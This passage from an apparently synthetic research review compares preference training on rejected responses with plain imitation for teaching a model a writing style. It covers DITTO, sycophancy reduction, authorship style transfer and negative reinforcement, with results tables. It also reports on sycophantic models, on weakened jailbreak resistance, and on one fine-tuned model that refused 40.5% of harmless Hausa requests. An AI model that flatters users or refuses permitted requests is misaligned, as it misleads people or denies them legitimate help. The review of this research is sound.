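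Their measurements modestly support the remark. They used a three-point scale to compare the model after SFT with the same model after a further round of DPO, on more than 300 prompts.

| Category | After SFT | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.469 | 2.593 | +0.124 |
| Open questions | 2.695 | 2.735 | +0.040 |
| Following instructions | 2.143 | 2.178 | +0.035 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 1.951 | 1.963 | +0.012 |
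| Knowledge | 2.218 | 2.123 | −0.095 |

Writing improved most, as the remark would predict. But the preference pairs targeted writing, along with instructions and safety, so the gain may reflect what the pairs covered. Li and colleagues call the change in knowledge negligible, although it is three quarters the size of the gain in writing. They did not compare the model with one that had received more good examples instead. The rejected responses for writing were the model's own samples that a reward model had scored lower, so the experiment tested the effect of preference pairs in general on overall writing quality, not the effect of anti-examples.

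### The space left over

A negative example shows one thing to avoid, but most of the alternatives may be bad too. Suppose each card in a game has one of three colours, one of three shapes and one of three sizes, and the hidden concept is a combination of two features, such as "red circle". There are 27 such concepts, and a large red circle fits three of them: "red circle", "large and red" and "large circle". Learning that this card is a good example leaves only those three concepts, while learning that it is a bad example leaves the other 24.

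A near miss teaches more once the learner has seen a good example. Suppose three concepts fit that example, but only "red circle" also fits a small red circle. If the small red circle is a bad example, it rules out "red circle" and leaves two concepts. A small red square fits none of the three, so as a bad example it would rule out nothing. But a well-chosen second good example can teach more than a near miss. If the small red circle were a good example, it would rule out the other two concepts and leave only "red circle".

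In 1953, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss found that people learn concepts less well from negative instances than from positive ones. But in *The relative effectiveness of positive and negative information feedback* (1970), college students who were told only when they were wrong did significantly better than students who were told only when they were right, when the researchers controlled how often each kind of feedback came. The feedback was on the students' own guesses, so it is closer to penalizing answers that a model wrote itself than to showing it someone else's mistakes. Neither finding transfers directly to gradient descent. A DPO pair always includes a good answer, so Hovland and Weiss's result counts mainly against the claim that bad examples alone teach better than good examples alone.

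### A voice has features

The case for teaching a style by showing what it is not applies only to styles defined mostly by what they leave out. Suppose the trainer wants sourdough advice in the voice of a gruff village baker who measures time in loaves and distrusts thermometers. Rejecting cheerful greetings and other boilerplate would remove some things the baker would never say, but it wouldn't teach the model to measure time in loaves. To teach that by rejection alone, the trainer would have to reject every other way of writing. A paragraph or two of the baker's own talk would show the voice directly.

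Anti-examples could still help once the model can roughly imitate the voice. Imitations of a distinctive style easily become caricatures, and a rejected reply that mentions loaves in every sentence would be a useful near miss.

Even plain writing has some features that have to be taught with a good example. The plain sourdough reply tells the baker to press the dough with a finger and watch the dent. A reply that said only that proofing times vary with conditions would also avoid every stock phrase, but it would be much less useful.

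## Do rejected responses beat imitation alone when the target is a style?

The mildest claim for rejected responses is that training on pairs teaches a style better than training on the good answers alone. Few published experiments compare the two methods using the same good answers. In the two that come closest, one on the habits of individual authors and one on sycophancy, pairs did better than imitation. For rewriting a text in another author's style, the advantage depends on how the researchers measure style.

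### Seven texts by one author

Shaikh and colleagues call their method DITTO, for Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization. They tried it on 20 authors from two public collections: ten students who wrote emails and blog posts, and ten journalists who wrote news articles. Each author supplied seven training texts and got a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model that could already follow instructions. The training has four steps:

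1. Train the model on the seven texts with SFT, and stop before it memorises them. A frozen copy of the result serves as the reference model.
2. Have the current model write ten answers to each of the seven prompts.
3. Run ten steps of DPO on pairs of texts from a ranking, with the higher-ranked text as the chosen response.
4. Return to step 2 with the updated model, until DPO has run for 40 steps.

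Step 3 ranks the author's texts first, then the current model's answers, then those from each earlier round, and finally the answers the model wrote straight after SFT. In 70% of the pairs, an author's text ranks above a current answer, and in 20% it ranks above an older one. The other 10% place a newer answer above an older one, on the assumption that the model is improving.

For comparison, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral on the same seven texts with SFT alone, for longer than in step 1. They also tested SPIN, an earlier method that likewise treats the model's own answers as rejected, and prompted Mistral and GPT-4 with and without the author's texts. As the judge, GPT-4 read a text by the author and two outputs, then picked the output more like the author's writing.

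| Method | Win rate, emails and blogs (%) | Win rate, news (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompt only | 27.3 | 18.1 |
| Mistral, author's texts in the prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 31.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4, author's texts in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 |

Each figure is a method's win rate against the other six methods combined, so both columns average 50%. The 15-point gap between DITTO and SFT on emails and blogs is therefore not DITTO's margin in a direct comparison of the two.

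DITTO scored higher than SFT for 18 of the 20 authors, tied with it for one and scored lower for one. More than half of the average gap on emails and blogs comes from two of the ten students, for whom SFT won only 18% and 28% of its comparisons. For the other eight, the gap averages 8.5 points, about the same as for the journalists. Imitating seven texts sometimes fails badly, and DITTO's advantage comes partly from avoiding those failures.

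Rejected responses do not always improve on imitation alone. SPIN used the same good texts as SFT, plus rejected responses, yet did worse than SFT on both collections. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that SPIN's design suits much larger datasets.

A second study used human judges. Sixteen participants, many of them PhD students, each wrote four emails, usually by editing drafts from GPT-4. Models trained on those emails then wrote new ones for two other tasks, and the participants chose between pairs of outputs without knowing which method had produced each. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons (88 of 128) and SFT won 55.5% (71 of 128). Only 32 comparisons were directly between the two. Shaikh and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but the participants were choosing the email they preferred and may have had reasons other than style.

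### What the model's own answers add

Shaikh and colleagues also varied the number of rejected answers while keeping the good texts the same. Using ten per text instead of two raised the win rate on emails and blogs by 21.1% of its starting value, and using more than ten added little. Using seven of the author's texts instead of one raised it by 15.4%. These results suggest that extra bad examples can be worth having, especially since the model generates them and no person has to write them. They don't prove that extra bad examples help more than extra good ones, because the two percentages have different starting points.

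The win rate also depended on when the model wrote the rejected answers. It fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the researchers sampled them all at the start of training. SFT reached a similar 56.8% in the main comparison, though possibly against different opponents. If the two figures are comparable, a fixed set of rejected answers added almost nothing to imitation here. A trainer who writes anti-examples in advance also has a fixed set.

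One possible explanation is that fresh rejected answers don't mainly work as examples of what to avoid. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO approximates SFT on the chosen responses when those stay fixed and the rejected ones are on-policy, meaning that the model in training wrote them. The main reason is visible in the DPO gradient. A model writes each text as often as its probability implies, and lowering every text in that proportion has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still add up to one:

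$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This cancellation would be complete if every pair had the same weight. But the weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is larger when the rejected answer has become more likely since the start of DPO. While $\beta\Delta$ is small, the weight is roughly $\tfrac12 - \beta\Delta/4$, and the average over fresh samples is

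$$\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big] \approx \frac{\beta}{4}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model. DPO subtracts this term, so the rejected answers mainly pull the model back towards the reference. This could be very useful with only seven good texts, because plain SFT can easily memorise them.

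One of DITTO's tests fits this account. When the researchers replaced the reference model with the current model at each round, which releases the brake, the win rate fell to 45.8%, and they suspected overfitting. The brake can't be the whole explanation, though. Pairs with older answers don't cancel in the same way, because the current model no longer writes those answers as often. Without the pairs that set an author's text above an older answer, the win rate fell from 70.1% to 63.6%.

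An anti-example isn't a fresh sample from the model either, so its push against a phrase like "Great question!" doesn't cancel out, and the model can learn to avoid that phrase. DITTO's success is therefore only indirect evidence for anti-examples.

The good texts remained essential. One of the researchers labelled 500 pairs of ordinary Mistral outputs according to which was closer to the emails they had in mind. DPO on those pairs performed worse than DITTO, which trained on four emails. Neither output in a pair was in the researcher's style, so the choice between them gave the model little information about that style.

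Shaikh and colleagues found that GPT-4 used words from stock assistant phrases such as "greatly appreciate" more often than DITTO did, even when GPT-4's prompt included the user's emails. They compared DITTO with GPT-4 here, not with SFT, so the result doesn't show that the rejected responses removed any boilerplate that imitation alone would have left.

DITTO also made the model for one student worse at programming. The model solved 13% of the problems on a programming test, down from 31% before training. Shaikh and colleagues don't report this test for SFT, so the loss could come from the rejected answers or from training on one person's emails and blog posts.

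### How close DITTO comes to the author

*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested DITTO again on the same two collections. Cho had also worked on DITTO, so the test was not fully independent. The judge was GPT-4o, a newer model, which was given five of an author's texts before choosing between two others. Cho and colleagues kept the ten authors in each collection whose writing GPT-4o identified most reliably.

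Another test compared DITTO's outputs with texts the target writers had written themselves. If the judge could not tell the two apart, DITTO would win half the time. It won 25% of the comparisons on the students' writing and 10% on news. DITTO had done best against other methods on news, so a method can have a high win rate against weak opponents and still be far from the target style.

Larger models had also made prompting more competitive. Claude 3 Sonnet, with examples of the author's writing in its prompt, beat Mistral trained with DITTO in 74% of comparisons on the students' writing and 86.5% on news. Cho and colleagues did not train an SFT model, so the evidence that DITTO beats imitation still comes from the original experiments.

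### The same revisions with and without the originals

*Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*, a 2026 blog post by an individual researcher, comes closer to testing anti-examples. The researcher first made Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sycophantic. It then answered 3,236 prompts that invited flattery or false agreement. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, criticised each answer according to one of seven written principles and revised it. One principle was not to open with praise unless it was earned. After filtering, 2,683 revisions remained.

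The researcher trained one copy of the sycophantic model to imitate these revisions through SFT, and another through DPO on pairs with the revision as the chosen response and the sycophantic original as the rejected one. The table shows the sycophancy rate on three tests, where lower is better.

| Test | Sycophantic model | SFT on revisions | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's false claim | 0.593 | 0.518 | 0.289 |
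| Changing an answer after "are you sure?" | 0.552 | 0.385 | 0.146 |
| Biased feedback on a text or solution | 0.195 | 0.142 | 0.061 |
| Average | 0.447 | 0.348 | 0.166 |

Qwen3-8B averaged 0.256 before any of this training, so SFT reversed only about half of the increase in sycophancy, while DPO left the model less sycophantic than it was originally.

The first two tests measure sycophantic agreement, which is partly a matter of correctness. The feedback test is the closest to style because it can detect unearned praise. On that test, SFT removed 27% of the sycophancy and DPO removed 69%.

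The outputs show a similar difference. When a user said they liked an argument about the Roman Empire, the SFT model replied, "I completely agree with your insightful analysis". On another prompt of this kind, the DPO model began with "I can see why you like this argument" and then described the argument's structure. The DPO model still tended to use something close to therapy-style phrasing, which the researcher counts as leftover sycophancy. When a user disliked a solution to a maths problem, its reply opened with "I understand why you might find the solution less than ideal".

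The researcher concludes that imitation can teach a model to stand firm but not to recognise when it should disagree. A simpler possible explanation is that the SFT run was too short. It took 40 update steps, while the DPO run took 160. Both runs were about one pass through the data, so the DPO run must have used batches about a quarter of the size. The learning rate was the same, and with the usual optimisers for language models, step size depends little on batch size, so four times as many steps can move a model much further. Three more passes of SFT would have taken a little over two minutes and might have closed some of the gap.

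Length is another problem, because the revisions were about 10% longer than the originals on average, and a model trained with DPO could learn to prefer longer answers from that difference alone. SFT did not use the originals, so a model trained with it could not learn from the difference. If the judge also favoured longer answers, DPO would look better than it was. The researcher acknowledges this and proposes a run that corrects for length.

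Qwen2.5-72B both wrote the revisions and judged the answers, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Both trained models learned from those revisions, but the one that moved further towards them would benefit more from any such bias. The experiment also covers only one model, and no one has independently checked it.

The choice of pairs mattered. The researcher's earlier DPO run used the same settings but different pairs, and it ended at 0.268, slightly worse than the original Qwen3-8B. Its rejected answers came from other models, while the successful run's came from the sycophantic model itself. The chosen answers also came from a different source, so we can't tell from this comparison which change made the difference.

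### Rewriting in another author's style

Authorship style transfer means rewriting a text to read like another author's work while keeping its meaning. *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization* (Liu, Agarwal and May, 2024) added preference training to imitation for this task. Its method, ASTRAPOP, first uses one model to turn each author's texts into neutral paraphrases, then trains another through SFT to turn the paraphrases back into the originals.

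In the second stage, the model rewrites the paraphrases in the style of a different author, and a reward model scores each rewrite on whether it moves towards the new author's style and away from the original author's. In early trials, models trained on these two rewards alone sometimes wrote almost nothing, so Liu and colleagues added a penalty for changing the length.

Liu and colleagues report that ASTRAPOP made better use of a handful of examples than prompting or SFT alone. But its second training stage replaces the target authors' real texts with the model's own rewrites. So besides bad examples, the preference-trained model had an extra stage of training and a reward model's scores for its rewrites, which the SFT model did not.

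In *AuthorMix*, Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained ASTRAPOP with and without the DPO stage on 2,000 texts from each of ten literary authors, then tested both versions on 100 pairs of authors. "Towards" in the table is the share of the distance from the old style to the new one that a rewrite covers. They calculated it with two models of style and combined each result with a measure of how much meaning survived. The last column is for a neutral paraphrase, with no attempt at the new author's style.

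| Measure | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Neutral paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the new style, main measure | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Combined with meaning, main measure | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Towards the new style, second measure | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Combined with meaning, second measure | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Away from the old style | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

DPO made no real difference on the main measure but helped considerably on the second, and neither result clearly outweighs the other. Once meaning is included, however, a neutral paraphrase scores slightly higher than the SFT model on the second measure, although the paraphrase makes no attempt at the new author's style.

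DPO clearly moved rewrites further from the old style, which fits the idea that preference training is better at removing a style than at teaching a new one. But the neutral paraphrase moved even further from the old style, so the DPO model may just have become blander.

Thillainathan and colleagues had people rate the DPO version but not the SFT version, so the ratings can't show which was better. The raters also hardly agreed with one another about style, and their ratings had no significant correlation with the main automatic measure. *HyperStyler* (2026) later tested four versions of ASTRAPOP with different rewards and input formats and found that none was consistently best across datasets.

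Imitation can also capture a style but reduce quality. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) measured how often a classifier attributed a generated abstract to the right author. Direct fine-tuning did best, at 49.8%, but its preference rate, the main measure of quality, was 38.1%, against 97.9% for a model that had only a prompt. A comparison of style alone would have missed this loss of quality. Anti-examples might reduce the loss, since a rejected response that is competent but in the wrong style wouldn't teach the model to write less competently, but this experiment included no preference training.

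### Tone, character and refusals

Other researchers have used DPO to change a model's conversational tone. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) made three open models more conversational and less formal. Its dataset has 10,884 samples on 256 topics, according to *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025). *HumT DumT* (2025) used DPO to make models sound less human. Prompting worked much worse, and the paper suggests that mentioning human closeness in a prompt made the outputs stilted. These results show that DPO can shift tone in either direction, but they don't show that it shifts tone more than imitating the chosen answers would.

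Preference pairs can also target a missing style. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes a second training stage for a model that already imitates a fictional character through SFT. To get rejected answers, the researchers removed the character's typical vocabulary from the prompt and ran the SFT model again. The resulting lines had the right meaning but were bland and lacked the character's voice. For the gruff village baker, such lines would make better anti-examples than replies full of boilerplate.

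*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested SFT and DPO on refusals in Hausa, a West African language. SFT made refusals more fluent, but one SFT model also refused 40.5% of harmless requests. Adding DPO cut that to 11%, and the model still refused harmful requests. The paper credits SFT with teaching the model how to refuse and DPO with teaching it when. The DPO pairs ranked refusals above answers that complied with harmful requests, so they did not reward better Hausa.

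With style, as with fluency in a language, a model mainly learns from pairs whatever separates the two answers. If the rejected answers are poorly chosen, training on pairs may even work worse than imitation. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that DPO did worse than SFT on a test of how reliably models follow instructions, possibly because the rejected answers had followed some of the instructions.

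### Updates, text and judges

Because DPO normally follows SFT, the model trained with rejected responses has usually had more updates. Shaikh and colleagues partly made up for this by training their SFT model for longer, but they did not give both methods the same number of steps. Doing so wouldn't be enough, because a DPO step and an SFT step can change a model by different amounts. A fairer test would train with each method until the model stops improving on separate validation texts, then compare the best version from each.

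DPO had more text to learn from than SFT. With DITTO's settings, SFT has only the author's seven texts, while DPO also uses about 280 answers that the model writes during training. The DPO steps use about 960 pairs, and nine out of ten include one of the author's texts, so each text appears more than 120 times. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, DPO had 2,683 more answers than SFT. Comparing SFT on 2,683 good answers with DPO on half as many pairs would be one way to equalise the amount of text. It would also be closer to the choice a trainer faces when good and bad answers take equally long to write.

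**Language models as judges.** Shaikh and colleagues tested their GPT-4 judge on texts by known authors. It picked the right student's text 81.8% of the time when the alternative was another student's text on the same topic, and 98.8% of the time when the alternative was an ordinary GPT-4 answer. The judge was much better at spotting assistant prose than at telling two people apart, so a model could win many comparisons just by sounding less like an assistant. This matters little to a trainer who only wants to remove boilerplate, but it weakens the claim that DITTO learned each author's voice. Researchers could measure boilerplate without a judge by counting stock phrases in the outputs of the SFT and DPO models.

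## Does the good answer, the bad answer or the gap between them do the teaching?

A preference pair could improve a model because its chosen response is good, because its rejected response shows a mistake, or because the two differ in a useful way. A trainer who knows which of these matters most can decide whether to spend time writing better plain replies, making the rejected boilerplate more realistic, or matching the two more closely. Researchers have defended all three explanations, but nearly all their experiments measured correctness or overall quality. Only one small experiment, on formatting, tested a feature of style.

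### Recognising a wrong answer

The most striking gains from bad answers come from multiple-choice tests. Hamdan and Yuret trained two copies of Mistral 7B, in a version that had been through pretraining only, on up to 6,615 school science questions. One copy learned the right answers. The other learned wrong answers, picked at random from each question's options. Both learned by ordinary imitation, so the second copy simply became better at giving wrong answers. The researchers then scored each option $a$ for a test question $q$ by

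$$\text{score}(a) = \log p_{+}(a\mid q) - \log p_{-}(a\mid q)$$

Here $p_{+}$ is the probability under the copy trained on right answers, and $p_{-}$ is the probability under the copy trained on wrong ones. The model's answer is the option with the highest score.

On ARC-Challenge, a test of 1,172 science questions, Mistral scored 60% before training, 66% with the right-answer copy alone and 81% with both copies. Most of the extra gain came when the number of wrong answers doubled from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points in only eight more training steps. Each doubling of the right answers added less than one point on average. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the scores were 83%, 85% and 96%.

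The model also learned more from wrong answers that were closer to the right one. It learned most from near misses to the same question, such as "salt water" when the question was which substance is a compound and the right answer was table salt. It learned less from wrong answers to other science questions, and least from unrelated phrases such as "is playing the piano". *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this ranking by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

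Even the unrelated phrases raised the score to 70%, though, which is higher than the score from right answers alone. Part of the gain may come from the scoring rule. Language models tend to give common phrases high scores whatever the question. A copy trained on irrelevant phrases learns to assign high probability to text unrelated to the question, so subtracting its score could cancel the effect of how common an option is and leave a measure of how well it fits the question. The further 11 points from near misses are better evidence that the content of a wrong answer matters.

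The sudden jump still appeared when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the copy trained on right answers with the original Mistral. The jump therefore did not require training on right answers, but the method still had good answers to draw on, because Mistral had learned plenty of science in pretraining and every test prompt began with 25 other questions and their right answers.

This experiment tests choosing among answers, which is easier than writing them because the test supplies a few well-formed options and the scoring rule only has to rank the right one highest. A model that writes its own answer also has to avoid all the bad text that isn't among the options. Using the same subtraction to pick each next token could produce nonsense. A sensible token with a probability of 0.5 under one copy and 0.1 under the other has a ratio of 5. A nonsensical token with probabilities of one in a million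 and one in a billion has a ratio of 1,000, so the subtraction would favor it. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that generating text with two copies is difficult and recommend the method for evaluating answers.

A trainer could use the same method on style by training one copy on plain replies and another on boilerplate. Together, the two copies would probably be good at detecting boilerplate, which would help in filtering data or picking the best of several drafts. But neither copy would have learned to stop writing "Great question!", and the one trained on boilerplate would write it more often.

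### Penalising the model's own mistakes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how a model that writes its own answers learns from bad ones. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, write eight solutions to each of 7,500 problems, and a program checked each final answer against the known one. One training run only raised the probability of correct solutions, another only lowered the probability of incorrect ones, and a third used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from both.

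The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts. AIME is a mathematics competition and is much harder than MATH.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
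| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

With one attempt per problem, learning only from mistakes worked about as well as learning only from successes. With 256 attempts, the model trained on successes did worse than the untrained model on both MATH and AIME, because it had lost some of the variety that the model trained on mistakes kept. The model trained on mistakes solved only two more of the 30 AIME problems than the untrained model, so the MATH results are stronger evidence.

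A second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length before answering. With that mode switched off, training on mistakes brought it to 94.0% on MATH, almost the 94.5% it reaches with the mode on. Training on successes didn't improve it. The model evidently had the ability already, and penalizing mistakes was enough to make it use that ability with the mode off.

The method also has a built-in brake. Because the model writes the solutions itself, it receives a penalty for a mistake only as often as it makes that mistake. If the mistaken token $y$ has probability $p_y$, the average changes in the logits are

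$$\Delta z_y \propto -p_y(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto p_y\,p_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

Both approach zero as $p_y$ does. By contrast, training on a fixed anti-example keeps lowering the probability of its boilerplate even after the model has almost stopped writing it, which is when the squeezing effect becomes dangerous. This shrinkage doesn't fully protect the model, since Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training on mistakes alone. Performance didn't decline when they also rewarded correct solutions at a tenth of the usual weight. They tested only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size.

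Whether this works for style depends on what the model would write instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of the MATH problems on the first attempt, so its next most likely solution was often right. But a chat model's next most likely opening may be another stock phrase. Suppose "Great question!" opens 60% of its answers, "Certainly!" opens 25%, and the other 15% are plain. One reversed SFT step on "Great question!" changes these shares to 45%, 36% and 19%, so "Certainly!" gains 11 points and the plain openings gain only 4.

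If the model keeps generating new answers during training and a program can detect both "Great question!" and "Certainly!", a model that switches from the first phrase to the second will soon be penalised for that too. A fixed set of anti-examples that all begin with "Great question!" can't correct this switch. The mathematics results are therefore more encouraging for a trainer who can detect a fault automatically than for one who writes all the bad examples in advance.

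### The case for the chosen response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* makes the opposite argument, that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines the result. Its analysis assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws, the chosen one from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected one from a distribution $\pi_l$. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

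At its optimum, training multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by the ratio of the text's frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones, raised to the power $1/\beta$. Anything equally common in both keeps its original weight. When $\beta$ is small, the exponent turns small differences into large ones. If exclamation marks appear in 50% of the chosen responses and 60% of the rejected ones, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of an exclamation mark fall by a factor of about 58. Real training stops long before it reaches this optimum.

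The formula treats chosen and rejected responses symmetrically, so it doesn't by itself show that the chosen ones matter more. But where chosen responses are very rare, the ratio is usually close to zero, however bad the rejected responses are. Two sets of rejected responses that differ only there should therefore produce similar models.

That step fails if the text is rare in both the chosen and the rejected responses, which is the situation that anti-examples address. Suppose a model opens 60% of its answers with boilerplate, but only 1% of the chosen responses and 1% of the rejected ones do. The ratio of those two rates is 1, so the formula leaves the habit unchanged. If 90% of the rejected responses open with boilerplate instead, the habit almost disappears. The rejected responses therefore have to contain the fault, though their quality otherwise hardly matters.

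The experiments used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT but not preference training. The researchers collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. Some datasets paired the best response with progressively better rejected ones, while others paired the worst response with progressively better chosen ones. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with a fixed competitor's and the score is corrected for length. Before preference training, the model scored 12.7%.

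| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 prompts (%) | UltraFeedback prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between the two, so the researchers built further datasets to separate the effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 or 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 or 1.4 when the chosen responses stayed the same.

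Plain imitation also came close to the best result in the table. SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses reached 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 36.5% for DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses. DPO on these pairs had a clearer lead on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, with a score of 62.2 against 57.1 for SFT.

When the researchers mixed in 10% of data with rejected responses that the model had written itself, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any they got from changing the quality of the rejected responses. This complicates the claim that rejected responses matter little, because their source can matter a good deal even if their quality doesn't. None of these datasets varied only the writing style while keeping quality constant.

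### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that pairs of mediocre answers can improve a model that already writes better ones, which would mean that the chosen response does not set a firm ceiling. The hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two answers and end up better than either.

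The first test of the idea used a countable feature, the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per answer.

| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Sections the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
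| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three sections made it write fewer sections, as expected. Training it to prefer answers with three sections over answers with two made it write 81 sections, with almost every word a new heading. When both answers had three sections, the number of sections barely changed, so preference training by itself wasn't the cause.

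The same thing happened with general quality, but the effect was smaller. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback pairs and removed responses from models that were about as good as the Llama models they were training, or better. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered the small Llama model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3, even though the chosen responses contained nothing it couldn't already write. Training it on the reversed pairs instead lowered the average to 63.2.

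Their main experiment again started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the chosen responses, and the even smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote all the rejected ones. Training on these pairs raised the Tülu model's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Its developers' own preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, brought the average to 63.0.

#### How large a gap is enough

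Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap must be using the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They made one dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of models, with the larger model's answers as the chosen responses and the smaller model's as the rejected ones. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model improved as the average gap between the two models' ratings grew to about 0.55, but wider gaps brought no further gain.

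Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. Their chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and their rejected ones from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. During training, the log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall does the most damage when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. A dataset with chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped, but less than the gap between its chosen and rejected responses would predict, probably because the chosen responses were far worse than the Tülu model's own.

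Chosen responses that are better on average can also be worse than the rejected ones in some respects. After the Tülu model was trained on the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, its average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so Geng and colleagues think the Tülu model may have learned this weakness from the chosen responses, which came from Qwen 3B. Data of this kind can also encourage sycophancy.

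#### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method that sorts inputs into two classes. The student and two teachers are vectors of weights, and a teacher is more accurate the closer its direction is to that of the true weights. Training teaches the student to prefer the labels of the better teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of the worse one, $\theta_r$. The average training step points in the direction

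$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Errors that the teachers share cancel in the subtraction. The difference points partly towards the true weights whenever $\theta_c$ is the more accurate teacher, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. The errors that don't cancel can still harm the student if they line up with its own errors, but this rarely happens with many dimensions and randomly chosen teachers. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help. Real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may line up more often than the proof assumes.

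Cancellation is also useful for style. If both replies in a sourdough pair end with the same unnecessary offer of help, the offer has little effect in DPO, whereas SFT on the chosen reply would teach the model to make it. The chosen response can therefore have faults, as long as the rejected one shares them.

### When each half of the loss matters

All these experiments compare models at the end of training. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026), looked at what the chosen and rejected responses contribute along the way. They took the answers that a fully trained model gave to new prompts and went back to earlier versions of the model saved during training. At each version, they calculated whether the next step would make those final answers more or less likely:

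$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

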